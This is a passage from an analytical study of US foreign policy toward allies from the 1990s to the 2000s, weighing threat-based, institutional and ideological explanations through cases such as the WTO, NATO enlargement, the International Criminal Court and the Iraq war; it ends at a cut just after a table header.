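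The timing is hard to reconcile with the threat explanation. In 1950, with American soldiers fighting in Korea, Truman gave up on getting the International Trade Organization through Congress. In 1994, with no Soviet Union, Congress accepted much stricter enforcement under the World Trade Organization (WTO). Waltz could answer that strong states write rules that suit them, and American negotiators did expect to win more cases than they lost. But the other countries would not agree to the rules on patents if the United States kept the power to block rulings. Congress still protected itself with a law that provides for a vote on leaving the WTO every five years, and any member can leave on six months' notice.

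The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), in force from January 1994, was a smaller case of the same kind. Mexico had asked for the talks in 1990 because it wanted secure access to the American market and more foreign investment. Canada joined them to protect what it had won in its own 1988 agreement with Washington, above all panels with members from both countries. These panels, rather than American courts, review the special duties that the United States puts on goods it considers subsidized or unfairly cheap. NAFTA extended them to Mexico. American tariffs on Mexican goods were already low, so the United States gave up little by lowering them, while Mexico had to open its market further. The larger American concession was giving up some control over its own trade law.

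A year later Mexico ran out of dollars. Congress balked at helping, so President Clinton lent from a Treasury fund that did not need its approval, offering up to $20 billion secured by Mexican oil revenue. The IMF lent almost as much, though European governments complained that the decision was rushed. Washington was generous to Mexico but high-handed with several other partners. Waltz quotes the political economist Susan Strange, who wrote that Mexico's fate was "decided in Washington more than Wall Street" and that the Fund had to follow despite German and Japanese misgivings.

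### Pressure on Japan, on Cuba's trading partners and over Asian finance

In May 1995, four months after the WTO opened, the Clinton administration threatened 100 percent tariffs on thirteen models of Japanese luxury car, worth about $5.9 billion a year. It wanted Japanese carmakers to buy more American parts, Japanese dealers to sell more American cars, and numerical measures of progress. Japan refused numerical targets and wanted the government kept out of private purchases. It also challenged the threatened tariffs at the WTO, where the United States would very probably have lost. Japan could not have brought such a challenge to much effect ten years earlier.

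The two governments settled on June 28, hours before the tariffs were due. Japanese companies announced plans to build more cars and buy more parts in North America, which some of them had intended anyway. The American negotiators published their own estimate of the plans' value, which the Japanese government declined to endorse. Washington gave up the targets and the tariffs. It had tried to coerce a close ally, as the threat explanation predicts, but the outcome fits Ikenberry's argument because a rule that the United States had just accepted helped Japan hold out.

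The Helms-Burton Act of March 1996 was directed at Cuba, but it also affected Canadian and European companies. Congress passed it after Cuban fighter jets shot down two small planes flown by exiles from Florida. It let Americans sue foreign companies that used property confiscated by the Cuban government, and it barred those companies' executives and their families from the United States. The allies wanted to trade with Cuba without American interference. Canada and the European Union passed laws forbidding their companies to comply, and the Union brought a case at the WTO.

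American officials said that the Helms-Burton Act concerned national security and that the WTO had no business judging it. Neither side wanted to test that claim. Clinton repeatedly suspended the right to sue under the act for six months at a time, the Europeans let their case lapse, and in 1998 the two sides reached a political deal. Reagan's pipeline sanctions had also penalized European companies for legal business in their own countries, but their target was a superpower. By 1996 Cuba had lost its Soviet patron and was less dangerous than it had been for decades, and the votes of Cuban Americans in Florida probably explain the law better than any foreign danger does. The law fits Waltz's warning about capricious policy.

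In September 1997, as a currency crisis spread from Thailand, Japan proposed an Asian Monetary Fund of about $100 billion. Several Southeast Asian governments liked the idea of faster loans with fewer conditions. The U.S. Treasury opposed the fund at once, arguing that borrowers would use it to avoid the IMF's conditions. The United States could also veto major decisions in the IMF and could not expect the same power in an Asian fund. China did not support Japan, and the plan had been abandoned by November. Washington gave up very little, though it did not object a year later when Japan offered the region $30 billion on its own.

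American help during the Asian financial crisis of 1997 was uneven. Thailand had been an ally since 1954 and had sent troops to Vietnam, but the United States put none of its own money into the Thai rescue in August. In December it promised South Korea $5 billion as a reserve, after its own diplomats and defence officials had pointed to the 37,000 American troops facing North Korea. This seems to fit the threat explanation, since the help went to the ally that still had an enemy. But there were other reasons for the difference. South Korea's economy was about three times as large, its default would have hurt American banks, and restrictions that Congress had imposed after the Mexican loan were still in force in August.

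### Three treaties

| Treaty | What most allies wanted | What Washington did | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on anti-personnel landmines, 1997 | A ban without exceptions | Sought exceptions, chiefly for Korea, and did not sign | Promised in 1998 to sign by 2006 if it found alternatives |
| Comprehensive nuclear test ban, 1996 | A permanent ban with the United States in it | Clinton signed first; the Senate voted it down in 1999, 51 to 48 | Kept to the halt in testing that it had begun in 1992 |
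| International Criminal Court, 1998 | A court that the great powers could not control | Voted against it in Rome; Clinton signed on the last day of 2000 but advised against ratifying it yet | Nothing binding |

Canada led the campaign against landmines, and every NATO member except the United States and Turkey signed the treaty. American officers said they needed mines to defend South Korea, which did not sign either, so the United States went against most of its allies partly to protect one. The United States also wanted the Security Council, where it has a veto, to control the criminal court's prosecutions, because it had more soldiers abroad than any other country and feared politically motivated charges against them. According to press reports during the Rome conference, Defense Secretary William Cohen warned his German counterpart that the United States might withdraw troops from Europe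 if Germany got the far-reaching court it wanted. If the reports are accurate, Cohen made the same kind of threat Kennedy had made over nuclear weapons, but on a matter much less important to American survival.

The leaders of Britain, France and Germany jointly appealed to the Senate to approve the test ban, and the Senate rejected it five days later. So public a rebuff is hard to imagine in 1983, when the United States needed the support of the same three governments to deploy its missiles in Europe. But the United States also resisted treaties during the Cold War. Reagan refused the Law of the Sea Convention in 1982, and the Senate took almost forty years to approve the Genocide Convention. We cannot attribute the refusals of the 1990s to the absence of a rival without comparing their number with that of earlier decades.

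### Enlarging NATO and bombing Serbia

Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic wanted to join NATO for protection against a Russian revival. The existing members disagreed about whom to admit. Germany cared most about Poland, which it borders, while France pressed for Romania and Italy for Slovenia. In June 1997 the Clinton administration announced that it would support only Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, and the alliance invited them a month later. They joined in March 1999. The United States had now promised to help defend three more countries that could contribute little to its own defense.

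Ikenberry's side saw NATO enlargement as an institution working as intended, since weak states asked the strongest one to commit itself and it did. Waltz saw an unchecked power following its "internal impulses". Clinton gave major speeches on enlargement in Milwaukee, Cleveland and Detroit, cities with many voters of East European descent, and American arms makers lobbied for new customers. In 1997 an American official told the Czechs that they were spending too little on defence, though Waltz thought their real problems were economic.

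Both descriptions seem accurate, since a promise of protection can also bring influence over the state that receives it. But Waltz also complains that enlargement added to American burdens and responsibilities, and a leader that takes on burdens for weaker states is not exploiting them. The case is also awkward for Ikenberry, who had written that a victor sure of lasting dominance has no reason to make new institutional bargains. The United States made one near the height of its power. He can reply that American leaders were less sure of the future than they sounded. Bush's staff had discussed admitting former Soviet allies as early as 1990, partly because they feared instability in Eastern Europe.

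The Kosovo war tested how far the United States would consult its allies on the use of force. NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days from March 1999 to stop its attacks on Kosovo's Albanians. The alliance acted without the approval of the UN Security Council, where Russia and China would have vetoed the operation. European governments wanted a say over the targets. France objected to several in Belgrade, and American commanders postponed or dropped some of them, though the United States was flying most of the missions. But the United States kept its stealth bombers and some other aircraft under American control. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, wanted to prepare for a ground invasion. Clinton had publicly ruled one out, and he had moved only partway toward Blair's position when Serbia gave in.

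The United States, then, was fairly restrained toward its allies, and American officers complained afterwards about running a war by committee. An institutionalist can point out that no Soviet threat forced it to accept this. The United States did break the rules of the UN Charter, but its allies broke them too. Waltz argues that only inclination decides when an unchecked power will act. His example is Bosnia, where the United States let a war run for years. He says it intervened in 1995 because Senator Robert Dole had challenged Clinton and because it wanted to keep its leadership in Europe. Even on this account, the United States wanted a leadership role that it could not keep by ignoring its allies.

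Some Europeans concluded that they needed forces of their own, and in December 1999 the European Union decided to create a force of up to 60,000 troops. Layne calls this kind of response "leash-slipping", in which states that do not fear an attack by the dominant power build up their forces to gain some independence from it.

### Mastanduno's comparison of security and economic policy

In "Preserving the Unipolar Moment" (1997), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno compared American policy since 1989 with what two realist theories implied for a state with no equal. Waltz's balance-of-power theory holds that states react to power itself. The leader should therefore expect new great powers to arise whatever it does, shed commitments it no longer needs, and watch closely whether others are gaining on it. Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory holds that states react to danger, which depends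 on a strong state's intentions as well as its strength. On this view the leader can delay the return of rivals by behaving in ways that do not frighten other states, so it can have reason for restraint even without an enemy.

Mastanduno found that American security policy matched Walt's theory and economic policy matched Waltz's. Washington kept its alliances, reassured Germany and Japan, tried to draw Russia and China into existing arrangements, and preferred to act with others. In trade, it pursued export markets aggressively and pressed its allies for concessions it had been less willing to fight for during the Cold War, when it worried more about their security than about competition from them.

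The economic evidence favours the threat explanation. With the Soviet Union gone, Washington had less reason to tolerate commercial losses to its allies, and it tolerated fewer of them. The main doubt is about timing. Pressure on Japan had been building since the mid-1980s along with the American trade deficit, and it eased after 1995 as Japan's economy stagnated, even though no new rival had appeared. The WTO agreement is also hard to reconcile with the threat explanation.

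The security record is evidence against the simple version of the threat explanation, because American restraint outlasted the need for help against Moscow. It is closer to what Ikenberry predicted, although Mastanduno found the same motive as in the Pentagon's leaked draft, which was to keep American primacy by making it tolerable. That motive can support restraint without binding rules, but it gives allies less security than a rule would, because it lasts only as long as leaders think reassurance is worth the effort.

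Mastanduno treated American good behaviour as a policy that required sacrifices. He argued that economic policy might undermine it by angering the allies that security policy was meant to reassure. Waltz understated this argument when he summarized Mastanduno as believing that the United States was too nice for others to fear. Mastanduno was also not sure that the policy would last, and concluded that "eventually, power will check power."

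## 2001 to 2008: The unilateral turn and the dispute over its cause

George W. Bush became president in January 2001, nine years after the Soviet Union dissolved. No rival had appeared or vanished since Clinton's last year. Yet within eighteen months the United States rejected one major treaty, withdrew from another and began pressing friendly governments to exempt Americans from a new international court. This timing is hard to explain if American restraint depended only on whether a rival existed, as the simplest threat explanation holds, because the change should then have come around 1992.

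### Two treaties and a court

In March 2001 Bush announced that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol, which required industrial countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. The American target was 7 percent below 1990 levels. Bush objected that the protocol would hurt the American economy and that it set no limits for China or India. European governments protested, then completed the detailed rules without the United States. In July his administration rejected a draft agreement on inspections for biological weapons, after more than six years of negotiation.

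In December 2001 Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that limited defences against missiles. Many European governments saw the treaty as the basis of nuclear arms control. A British newspaper report quoted in *Unilateralism and U.S. Foreign Policy* (Malone and Khong, 2003) predicted that the decision would worsen fears of "a new surge of American unilateralism". Those fears led to little resistance, and Britain and Denmark later let the United States upgrade radar stations on their territory for its new missile defences.

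The administration went further against the International Criminal Court, which can try Americans for war crimes committed in a member country. In May 2002 it renounced Clinton's signature of the court's treaty. It then asked governments around the world to promise never to hand Americans over to the court. In June it vetoed the renewal of a UN mission in Bosnia, and in July the Security Council gave peacekeepers from countries that had not joined the court a year's immunity from it.

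A law that Bush signed in August 2002 cut off military aid to members of the court that refused to make this promise. It exempted NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea and a few other allies. In July 2003 the administration suspended aid to about 35 countries, including six that were about to join NATO. In November it restored some of those six countries' aid for projects that supported the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

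The sums were small, but this was open coercion of friendly governments, and the United States applied it unevenly. The allies it needed most escaped the penalty, which fits the threat explanation if terrorism takes the place of the Soviet Union. An ally's usefulness seems to have mattered more than NATO membership, though an institutionalist could argue that membership protected those who had it. Japan and South Korea had the same exemption without belonging to NATO, and the six candidates got some of their aid back before they joined.

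Georg Nolte, a German lawyer writing in Malone and Khong's book, considers it worse for the United States to try to change what other countries had agreed than to stay out of the International Criminal Court, because most delegations had made large concessions to the United States when they drafted the treaty. He also thinks American pressure helped persuade France and Russia, which had doubts of their own, to support the court.

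### The case for acting alone

The columnist Charles Krauthammer was among the Americans who wanted the United States to use its power more freely. In *The Unipolar Moment Revisited* (2002), he called for a "new unilateralism" that would openly aim to keep American dominance. He thought the United States had no great-power enemies and that the main danger came from hostile smaller states with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. He saw treaties and international institutions largely as a way for weaker countries and American liberals to constrain the United States.

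Krauthammer wrote that the United States should act with others if possible, without becoming "hostage" to them. He quoted Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's formula that "the mission determines the coalition" and contrasted it with the Gulf War of 1991, when the United States stopped after freeing Kuwait. Brent Scowcroft, the former national security adviser, explained that the Arab allies would have deserted if American forces had gone on to occupy Iraq. Krauthammer took this as a warning against letting partners set the goal. It is also good evidence that weaker partners could limit American war aims when the Soviet Union was close to collapse.

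He judged rules by what the United States gained from them. He thought the country should accept limits on its sovereignty in the WTO, because trade benefits everyone, and that it had no need to "act the superpower" over steel tariffs. He rejected Kyoto because growing emissions in countries without limits would cancel out the American cuts. He considered the criminal court worse because it would permanently constrain American decisions about war.

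Krauthammer also argued that a leader gathers more partners by showing that it will go ahead without them. Syria joined the Gulf War coalition in 1990, he said, because nobody wants to be left behind when the dominant state acts. His other example was Yemen, which obstructed the investigation of an attack on an American warship in 2000 but cooperated against terrorism after the United States overthrew the government of Afghanistan. Both states were dictatorships that had reason to fear American power. The argument works less well for democratic allies. France and Germany refused to support the invasion of Iraq in 2003 even after it was clear that Bush would go ahead.

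In 1990 Krauthammer guessed that unipolarity might last thirty or forty years, and by 2002 he thought that estimate was too low. A government that shared his confidence would lack the main motive Ikenberry gives for investing in new rules, so the refusals of 2001 and 2002 are consistent with both explanations. The institutional explanation would be harder to defend if the United States had also abandoned the old rules.

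### Can an institution bind its strongest member?

In 2001 Schweller raised a dilemma for Ikenberry's theory, writing that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". An institution that depends on a strong state for money and force can discipline weaker members, but the strong state controls it. If the institution is independent, it has no means of making the strong state obey. NATO is an example of the first kind, since it can hardly act without American forces. The International Criminal Court is an example of the second, because it has its own prosecutor but no way to arrest an American general in the United States.

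The letters of Jervis and colleagues, published in 2002, contain two replies. Jervis agreed that institutions cannot stop a major power at the moment of decision, but argued that they may already have changed what it wants and what it is able to do, because officials get used to working through them and companies and government departments come to depend on them. Institutions also affect which tools exist when a crisis comes. Jervis's example is chemical weapons, which the armed forces of Britain, Germany and the United States disliked and neglected between the world wars, so their leaders found them much less attractive in the second. He also doubted that Washington would have promised to defend Eastern European countries if NATO had not been there to extend.

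Trade is his best case. The GATT's tariff cuts increased trade, and with it the number of people who wanted more. The GATT also accustomed governments to mild judgment by outsiders, which prepared the way for the WTO. But Jervis admitted that such effects are hard to trace, and that American power and distance from other great powers let the United States resist them. For that reason he found Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry.

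Henry Nau thought both sides had overlooked identity. He pointed out that in Ikenberry's own account, binding institutions are most likely when the gap in power is extreme and the states are democracies, which would make power and the type of state the main causes and the institutions a result. Schweller had attributed the absence of a coalition against the United States to the "benign nature of American intentions", which Nau found an odd argument from a realist who expects great powers to expand when they can. Nau argued that the Western democracies do not feel threatened by one another's armies because they share standards for when a government may legitimately use force.

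Schweller replied that American democracy had been compatible with isolation before the Second World War and activism after it, and with both protectionism and free trade. He also denied that the United States had held back since the Cold War, citing its rush to enlarge NATO and its deployment of troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and the Balkans. His point about democracy is a serious problem for identity as an explanation of what happened after 2001, because the United States and France were as democratic in 2002 as in 1998. Nau can explain why the French did not fear an American attack, but not why Washington paid less attention to French objections.

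Schweller also complained that Jervis's argument is very hard to disprove, because Jervis can respond to any broken rule by saying that more would have been broken without the institutions. As a test, he proposed counting how often member states break an institution's rules over time. If Jervis is right about habit and learning, violations should become rarer even as the leading state loses power. If they become more common while the leader is clearly declining, the institution's long-run effects were weak. Robert Gilpin, a realist who thought that orders serve the strongest state and decay with it, would expect violations to become more common.

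The Bush years could not settle this, because the United States was not clearly in decline. Much of what Bush did also would not count as breaking the rules, since states are free to refuse treaties and the ABM Treaty allowed either party to leave with notice. The invasion of Iraq without Security Council authorization is the best-known exception.

Charles Glaser, a political scientist at George Washington University, developed Schweller's criticism in *A Flawed Framework* (2019). He accepts that breaking an agreement can damage a state's reputation and make others less willing to cooperate later. But when the stakes are high, as in a major war or a crippling trade war, the gain may be larger than the damage. It comes at once, while the damage is spread over years that leaders tend to discount. A simple formula, which is not Glaser's, makes the point. A leader breaks an agreement when

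$$G > \frac{c}{r}$$

where *G* is the immediate gain, *c* is the yearly cost to its reputation, and *r* is the rate at which it discounts the future. Suppose *c* is 5 and *G* is 30. A patient government with *r* at 0.1 counts the total damage as 50 and keeps the agreement. An impatient one with *r* at 0.25 counts it as 20 and breaks it.

Glaser thinks the allies understood in the 1940s that institutions offer little protection when the stakes are high. Britain and France did not trust a purely European institution to contain a recovered West Germany, and wanted American power in Europe instead. They accepted the risk of depending on the United States because they needed protection from the Soviet Union and thought Americans had little interest in exploiting them. If he is right, European trust depended more on apparent American intentions than on institutions, and American conduct could quickly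 damage that trust.

### Clinton and Bush compared

Skidmore (2011), in *The Unilateralist Temptation in American Foreign Policy*, argues that Bush's unilateralism resulted largely from the end of the Cold War. In his account, the United States made rules more than it followed them even before 1989. Its allies tolerated the exemptions it claimed because they needed its protection, and it supplied strong institutions and other shared benefits because it needed allies. Without the Soviet threat, Washington became less willing to supply these benefits and other governments less willing to accept the exemptions. Skidmore adds that presidents found it harder to resist powerful domestic groups that stood to lose from international commitments.

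Skidmore supports this with sixteen case studies from several areas of policy, and he devotes a chapter to comparing Clinton with Bush. The two presidents had very different beliefs about international cooperation, so if beliefs decided policy, the United States should have acted differently under each on similar issues. Similar results would suggest that the country's position in the world decided it. Skidmore finds that structural pressures explain the cases better, and that important unilateral habits continued under Barack Obama. The issues in the table below show how such a comparison works and why the answer depends on what one measures.

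| Issue | Clinton | Bush |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Signed it but never sent it to the Senate | Rejected it |
| Criminal court | Signed the treaty but advised against ratifying it yet | Renounced the signature and penalized some members |
| Missile defence | Sought changes to the ABM Treaty and postponed deployment | Left the treaty |
| Biological weapons inspections | Negotiated, with many reservations | Rejected the draft |
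| Force without Security Council approval | Iraq in 1998, Serbia in 1999 | Iraq in 2003 |

Clinton's and Bush's records on legal obligations look alike except on the ABM Treaty. No president could have ratified Kyoto as it stood, because the Senate had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining any climate agreement that set no limits for developing countries. But their treatment of allies looks quite different, because Clinton kept negotiating and did not cut off aid over the International Criminal Court. Zyla describes the difference as one of manner, with Clinton acting alone "with a 'smile'" and Bush "with an attitude". This seems to understate it, since Bush also suspended aid.

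Skidmore's comparison also cannot show that the end of the Cold War caused the unilateral turn, because Clinton and Bush both governed after it. The similarities between them can show only that Bush's ideology was not the sole cause. Testing the effect of the Cold War's end requires a comparison with earlier presidents, and that evidence is mixed. Malone and Khong date the trend toward unilateralism from the late 1980s, which fits Skidmore. But one of the harshest practices their contributors describe began in 1986, before the Cold War ended. Each year the president had to certify that countries producing or shipping illegal drugs were cooperating with the United States, and those that failed lost aid and American support for international loans. According to Monica Serrano, Washington penalized Colombia but routinely approved Mexico, though 70 percent of the cocaine meant for the American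 market passed through Mexico.

In another chapter, Rosemary Foot finds that American participation in human rights treaties improved after the Cold War. The United States ratified the main covenant on civil and political rights in 1992 and the convention against racial discrimination in 1994, both with large reservations. Skidmore's theory would not predict this improvement, but the treaties are weak evidence against it because they imposed very little burden on Washington.

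### Treaty counts and steel tariffs

In 2003 Ikenberry disputed the view that multilateralism was ending. He distinguished its foundations, the alliances and the open trading system, from the growing number of individual treaties built on them. He argued that the Bush administration was rejecting some of the treaties but leaving the foundations alone.

Part of his evidence is that the United States had roughly 150 multilateral treaties in force in 1950, 400 in 1980 and almost 600 in 2000, and that from 1996 to 2000 it ratified about as many as in earlier postwar periods. He concluded that there were more treaties for it to refuse, and that it had not become much less willing to join them. A country that accepts 60 percent of the treaties it is offered will refuse 40 out of 100 but 120 out of 300, so it looks much more unilateral even though its acceptance rate is the same.

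His figures may not support this as well as he thought. He reports that the number of international treaties more than tripled between 1970 and 1997. If the American total grew evenly between the dates he gives, it rose from about 317 to 570 over the same period, which is less than double, so the American share would have fallen noticeably. The comparison is rough, because the world total probably includes many regional treaties that the United States could not join.

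The counts also stop in 2000, before the period in dispute, and they give a minor technical agreement the same weight as the Kyoto Protocol. They omit some of the most important commitments, such as the North American Free Trade Agreement, because American presidents conclude most international agreements without asking the Senate for a treaty vote. Later figures support Ikenberry's case a little. John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser in Bush's second term, has noted that the Senate approved 163 treaties during the Bush presidency. Many dealt with routine matters such as extradition.

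Ikenberry explains the refusals partly by a change in the treaties. The older agreements had vetoes, weighted votes and escape clauses that protected American freedom of action. Newer ones, such as the treaty creating the International Criminal Court, had fewer of these protections. On this view, other governments were asking for more restraint than they had asked for in 1945, and the United States refused. He admits the WTO is an exception, since its rules are binding and Washington was one of its main supporters.

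American conduct in the WTO is a better test of the foundations than any count. The organization's first ruling against the United States, on gasoline in 1996, involved small stakes. In March 2002 Bush put tariffs of up to 30 percent on many kinds of imported steel. The European Union, Japan, South Korea and others brought a case and won it in November 2003. The EU was ready to put tariffs on $2.2 billion of American goods, chosen partly to hurt states that mattered in the 2004 election. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December, more than a year early, saying they had served their purpose.

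The government that had ignored its allies over Kyoto gave way to them on steel. Jervis's mechanism is visible here, because American manufacturers that used imported steel and exporters who feared retaliation both wanted the tariffs gone. But the threat of retaliation probably mattered most. In an earlier article, which Schweller quoted back at him, Jervis had written that handing money to a robber does not count as following shared rules. The comparison with robbery is unfair, because the European Union was using a right that the United States had agreed to. Yet the EU could enforce that right only because its market was large. A small country that won the same ruling would have had much less effect.

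NATO also fits Ikenberry's argument. In May 2003 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to admit seven more countries. The Bush administration thus extended America's most serious promise, to defend the new members, while avoiding new obligations elsewhere. As in 1999, enlargement also brought the United States influence.

In the same article, Ikenberry concedes that the United States was "deeply ambivalent" about permanent commitments after 1945 and that the Soviet threat was "critical in overcoming these doubts". This is close to the threat explanation of how the commitments began. He still claims that they continued for other reasons, and the record on steel and NATO is reasonably good evidence for that claim.

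### Weak pressure from outside

In their 2008 book *World Out of Balance*, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth gave the most systematic account of how freely a state without rivals can act. They examined the outside pressures that the main theories of international relations expect to restrain the United States, and found that none had much effect on American security policy.

They built on Wohlforth's earlier argument that the United States was too strong for other states to combine against, and held that balancing works only against a state whose power is below a certain threshold. They found ordinary explanations, such as Russia's wish to sell weapons, for most of the cases in which some scholars thought governments were using diplomacy instead of coalitions to obstruct Washington. They thought trade gave other countries little influence over American security policy, partly because the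 United States depended less on trade than most of them did.

Brooks and Wohlforth's argument about reputation bears most directly on the institutional explanation. They argue that a state has separate reputations on different issues, whereas institutionalists often assume that a state that breaks or leaves one agreement will find it harder to get cooperation on others. In their view, a government that leaves an arms treaty may look unreliable on arms control, but its partners can still trust it on trade, where they have different evidence. Brooks and Wohlforth also doubt that a loss of legitimacy would stop the United States for long, since a leading state has some power to change what others consider legitimate.

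British and Danish help with missile defence after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty supports the argument that American leaders faced weak outside pressure. The steel dispute doesn't contradict this argument, which was about security, where Europe had no comparable way to retaliate. The argument also wasn't a recommendation that the United States act alone. A leader under weak outside pressure can do more with little penalty, but whether acting alone is wise remains a separate question.

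It also leaves open why the change came in 2001, since the pressures were already weak in 1993, when Washington was negotiating the WTO. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that scholars who link unipolarity to unilateralism confuse a distribution of power with a policy. Ikenberry makes a similar point from history, noting that the United States was already the most powerful country when it proposed the League of Nations in 1919 and when it helped found the United Nations in 1945.

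### The beliefs of a few officials

Unipolarity may matter because it lets leaders follow their own ideas. Ikenberry suggests that when no rival punishes mistakes, the views of a few senior officials count for more. Ivo Daalder and James Lindsay give such an account in Brookings' *America Unbound*, tracing Bush's policy to his own beliefs, including a disdain for the institutions that presidents from Truman to Clinton had supported.

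The timing supports them. George W. Bush rejected Kyoto and the biological weapons draft before the attacks of September 2001, so the attacks cannot have caused those decisions. Brookings' *Unilateralism* (2007) calls the elder George Bush an "arch-multilateralist" and his son an "arch-unilateralist". This overstates the contrast, given the elder Bush's dealings with Europe over defence, but the two did treat the United Nations very differently when they went to war with Iraq.

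Still, these beliefs were partly about the absence of a rival. *America Unbound*, an excerpt from Daalder and Lindsay's book published by the Center for American Progress, reports that Clinton's critics accused him of failing to see that the Soviet collapse had left the United States free to act as it liked. If Bush's advisers reasoned this way, the absence of a rival affected policy through their beliefs, and the two accounts are parts of the same explanation. Every president after the Soviet collapse had this freedom, but Bush's circle was keener than Clinton's to use it.

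The second Bush term is useful evidence because policy softened while the distribution of power hardly changed. In March 2005 the United States let the Security Council refer the killings in Darfur, in western Sudan, to the International Criminal Court, which it had tried to weaken. In October 2006 Bush lifted the ban on military training for 21 countries that had refused to exempt Americans from the court's jurisdiction, and in early 2008 Congress repealed what remained of the ban on military aid. By then the war in Iraq had shown the United States the value of having partners.

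Another reason was testimony from General Bantz Craddock, who commanded American forces in Latin America. He had told Congress that the ban was reducing American influence and that China was offering military training in place of the United States. China was nowhere near a peer rival in 2006, but the penalty did more harm to American interests once other countries could get training elsewhere. This is how the threat explanation says a rival protects weaker states.

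### Fighting with partners

If the absence of a rival encouraged the United States to act alone, the effect should be clearest in war, where partners slow it down and American forces least need help. Sarah Kreps tested this in *Coalitions of Convenience* (2011). She asks why the United States has often gone to war with partners and international approval since the Cold War, although it could have won most of these wars by itself.

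Kreps examines four cases in detail. She explains whether leaders act alone or with partners by how soon they think they have to act and how large an effort they expect. Partners share the burden and make the war look more legitimate, but winning them over takes time. Leaders therefore have good reason to act with others when they can wait and expect a long or expensive operation, but not when they feel hurried and expect an easy victory.

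| Intervention | Time pressure | Expected effort | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | Months to prepare | More than 500,000 American troops | Security Council approval and a large coalition |
| Haiti, 1994 | Little | About 20,000 troops, then a long period of reconstruction | Security Council approval; a UN force took over in 1995 |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | Severe after the September attacks | A few hundred soldiers on the ground at first | Fought mostly on its own terms; partners took on more later |
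| Iraq, 2003 | Severe, as the administration saw it | A quick victory and early withdrawals | No Security Council approval and few partners in combat |

Kreps compares this explanation with three others: international norms, domestic politics and the power of states in the region. Norms should have had much the same influence in 1994 as in 2001, so they don't easily explain why the United States behaved so differently. Regional power might explain why Washington wanted Arab partners in 1991, but not why it went to the Security Council over Haiti, where no neighbour could have obstructed an American invasion. Domestic politics is harder to rule out, because Congress and the public usually prefer to share the burden of a war, and that preference is also part of her own reasoning about burdens.

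Afghanistan is probably her best case because American policy changed during the same war. NATO had declared the September attacks an attack on all its members, but Washington at first made little use of its offer of help. As the urgency passed and the work of holding the country together grew, Washington wanted allied troops badly, and NATO took command of the international force in August 2003. That was five months after the invasion of Iraq, under the same president and with the same distribution of power.

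The weak point in Kreps's explanation is that time pressure depends on what leaders believe. In January 2002, Bush said of hostile states and their weapons that "time is not on our side," but many allied governments saw no emergency in Iraq. If Bush's beliefs made him feel hurried, then Kreps's account of Iraq is incomplete without the one based on leaders' beliefs.

Her reasoning also implies, contrary to the threat explanation, that a leading state without a rival can usually wait for partners, because it faces few real emergencies. The end of the Cold War also made Security Council approval easier to get. For most of the period before 1990, a Soviet veto would have stopped the Council from authorizing an American war, and the Council approved the defence of South Korea in 1950 only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting it.

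A state can, however, fight alongside allies without showing restraint toward them. In 1991 the Arab partners helped determine where the war stopped, and in 1999 France kept some sites in Belgrade off the target list. In Afghanistan and Iraq, Washington followed Rumsfeld's formula of setting the goal first and then asking who would join. Allies could refuse, and several did over Iraq. Washington reacted angrily and, for a time, barred their companies from bidding for the main reconstruction contracts. Allies that joined shared the costs but had little say in the decision to go to war.

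## American domestic support after the common enemy was gone

An American president needs help at home to treat allies generously. Congress has to fund the aid, the Senate has to approve the treaties, and opening the market to imports puts some voters out of work. A rival may therefore restrain the leading state indirectly, by making enough legislators and voters willing to support allies. In 1946, for example, fear of the Soviet Union probably won the last few Senate votes needed for the British loan.

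If the Soviet threat encouraged restraint indirectly, by sustaining support for it at home, that support should have faded slowly once the threat was gone. Politicians who made their careers during the Cold War would have kept their habits for a while, and younger ones would have gradually replaced them. This delay could explain why the sharpest turn toward unilateralism came under George W. Bush, a decade after the Soviet collapse. But the explanation needs evidence that domestic support for restraint fell, and that it fell because the threat had gone.

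### The case for a collapse

In *Dead Center*, Kupchan and Trubowitz (2007) argue that both things happened. They use the term "liberal internationalism" for a policy that combined American military power with cooperation through alliances and institutions. Only the cooperation involves restraint toward allies.

In their account, this policy needed support from both parties. Treaties require a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and one party rarely holds that many seats. Allies could not have relied on commitments that changed with each election, and neither party would have risked making commitments in peacetime if the other was going to attack it for doing so. The Cold War helped keep the parties together, because politicians who opposed the policy risked looking soft on communism, while those who sounded reckless frightened voters who feared nuclear war. Economic interests also helped, since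 Northern industry exported to Europe, the South sold raw materials abroad and had many military bases, and postwar growth eased class conflict.

Kupchan and Trubowitz's main measure is the share of foreign policy votes in Congress that were bipartisan. They count a vote as bipartisan if majorities of both parties took the same side, or if the parties' levels of support differed by less than 20 percentage points. Between the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the Tet Offensive in Vietnam in 1968, nearly three-quarters of foreign policy votes were bipartisan, against about half of domestic ones. The share fell after the Second World War and recovered as the Cold War began, which is what the threat explanation predicts. It fell again from the 1970s, rose briefly early in Reagan's presidency, and reached its lowest point since 1945 in the mid-1990s.

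They also describe how, once less seemed to be at stake abroad, Republican senators left important ambassadorships empty by refusing to confirm Clinton's nominees. Chuck Hagel, himself a Republican senator, attributed such obstruction to "a deep dislike and distrust for President Clinton." The public was paying less attention too, and the main television networks cut their airtime for international news by more than 65 percent between 1989 and 2000.

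On this account, each party kept the half of the old policy that it liked. Democrats grew uneasy about using force, and Republicans grew uneasy about institutions. In 1999, 60 percent of Democrats thought diplomacy was a better route to security than military strength, compared with 46 percent of Republicans. If this account is right, some restraint toward allies survived the end of the old consensus, but it depended much more on which party held the White House.

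### The same votes, counted differently

Chaudoin, Milner and Tingley (2010), in *The Center Still Holds*, found no lasting collapse. Their main objection is that Kupchan and Trubowitz counted every kind of vote together. Procedural votes decide how the House will debate a bill rather than whether to pass it, and members usually follow their party leaders on them whatever they think of the bill. Almost 30 percent of the House foreign policy votes from 1953 to 2003 were procedural.

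| Measure | Used by | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
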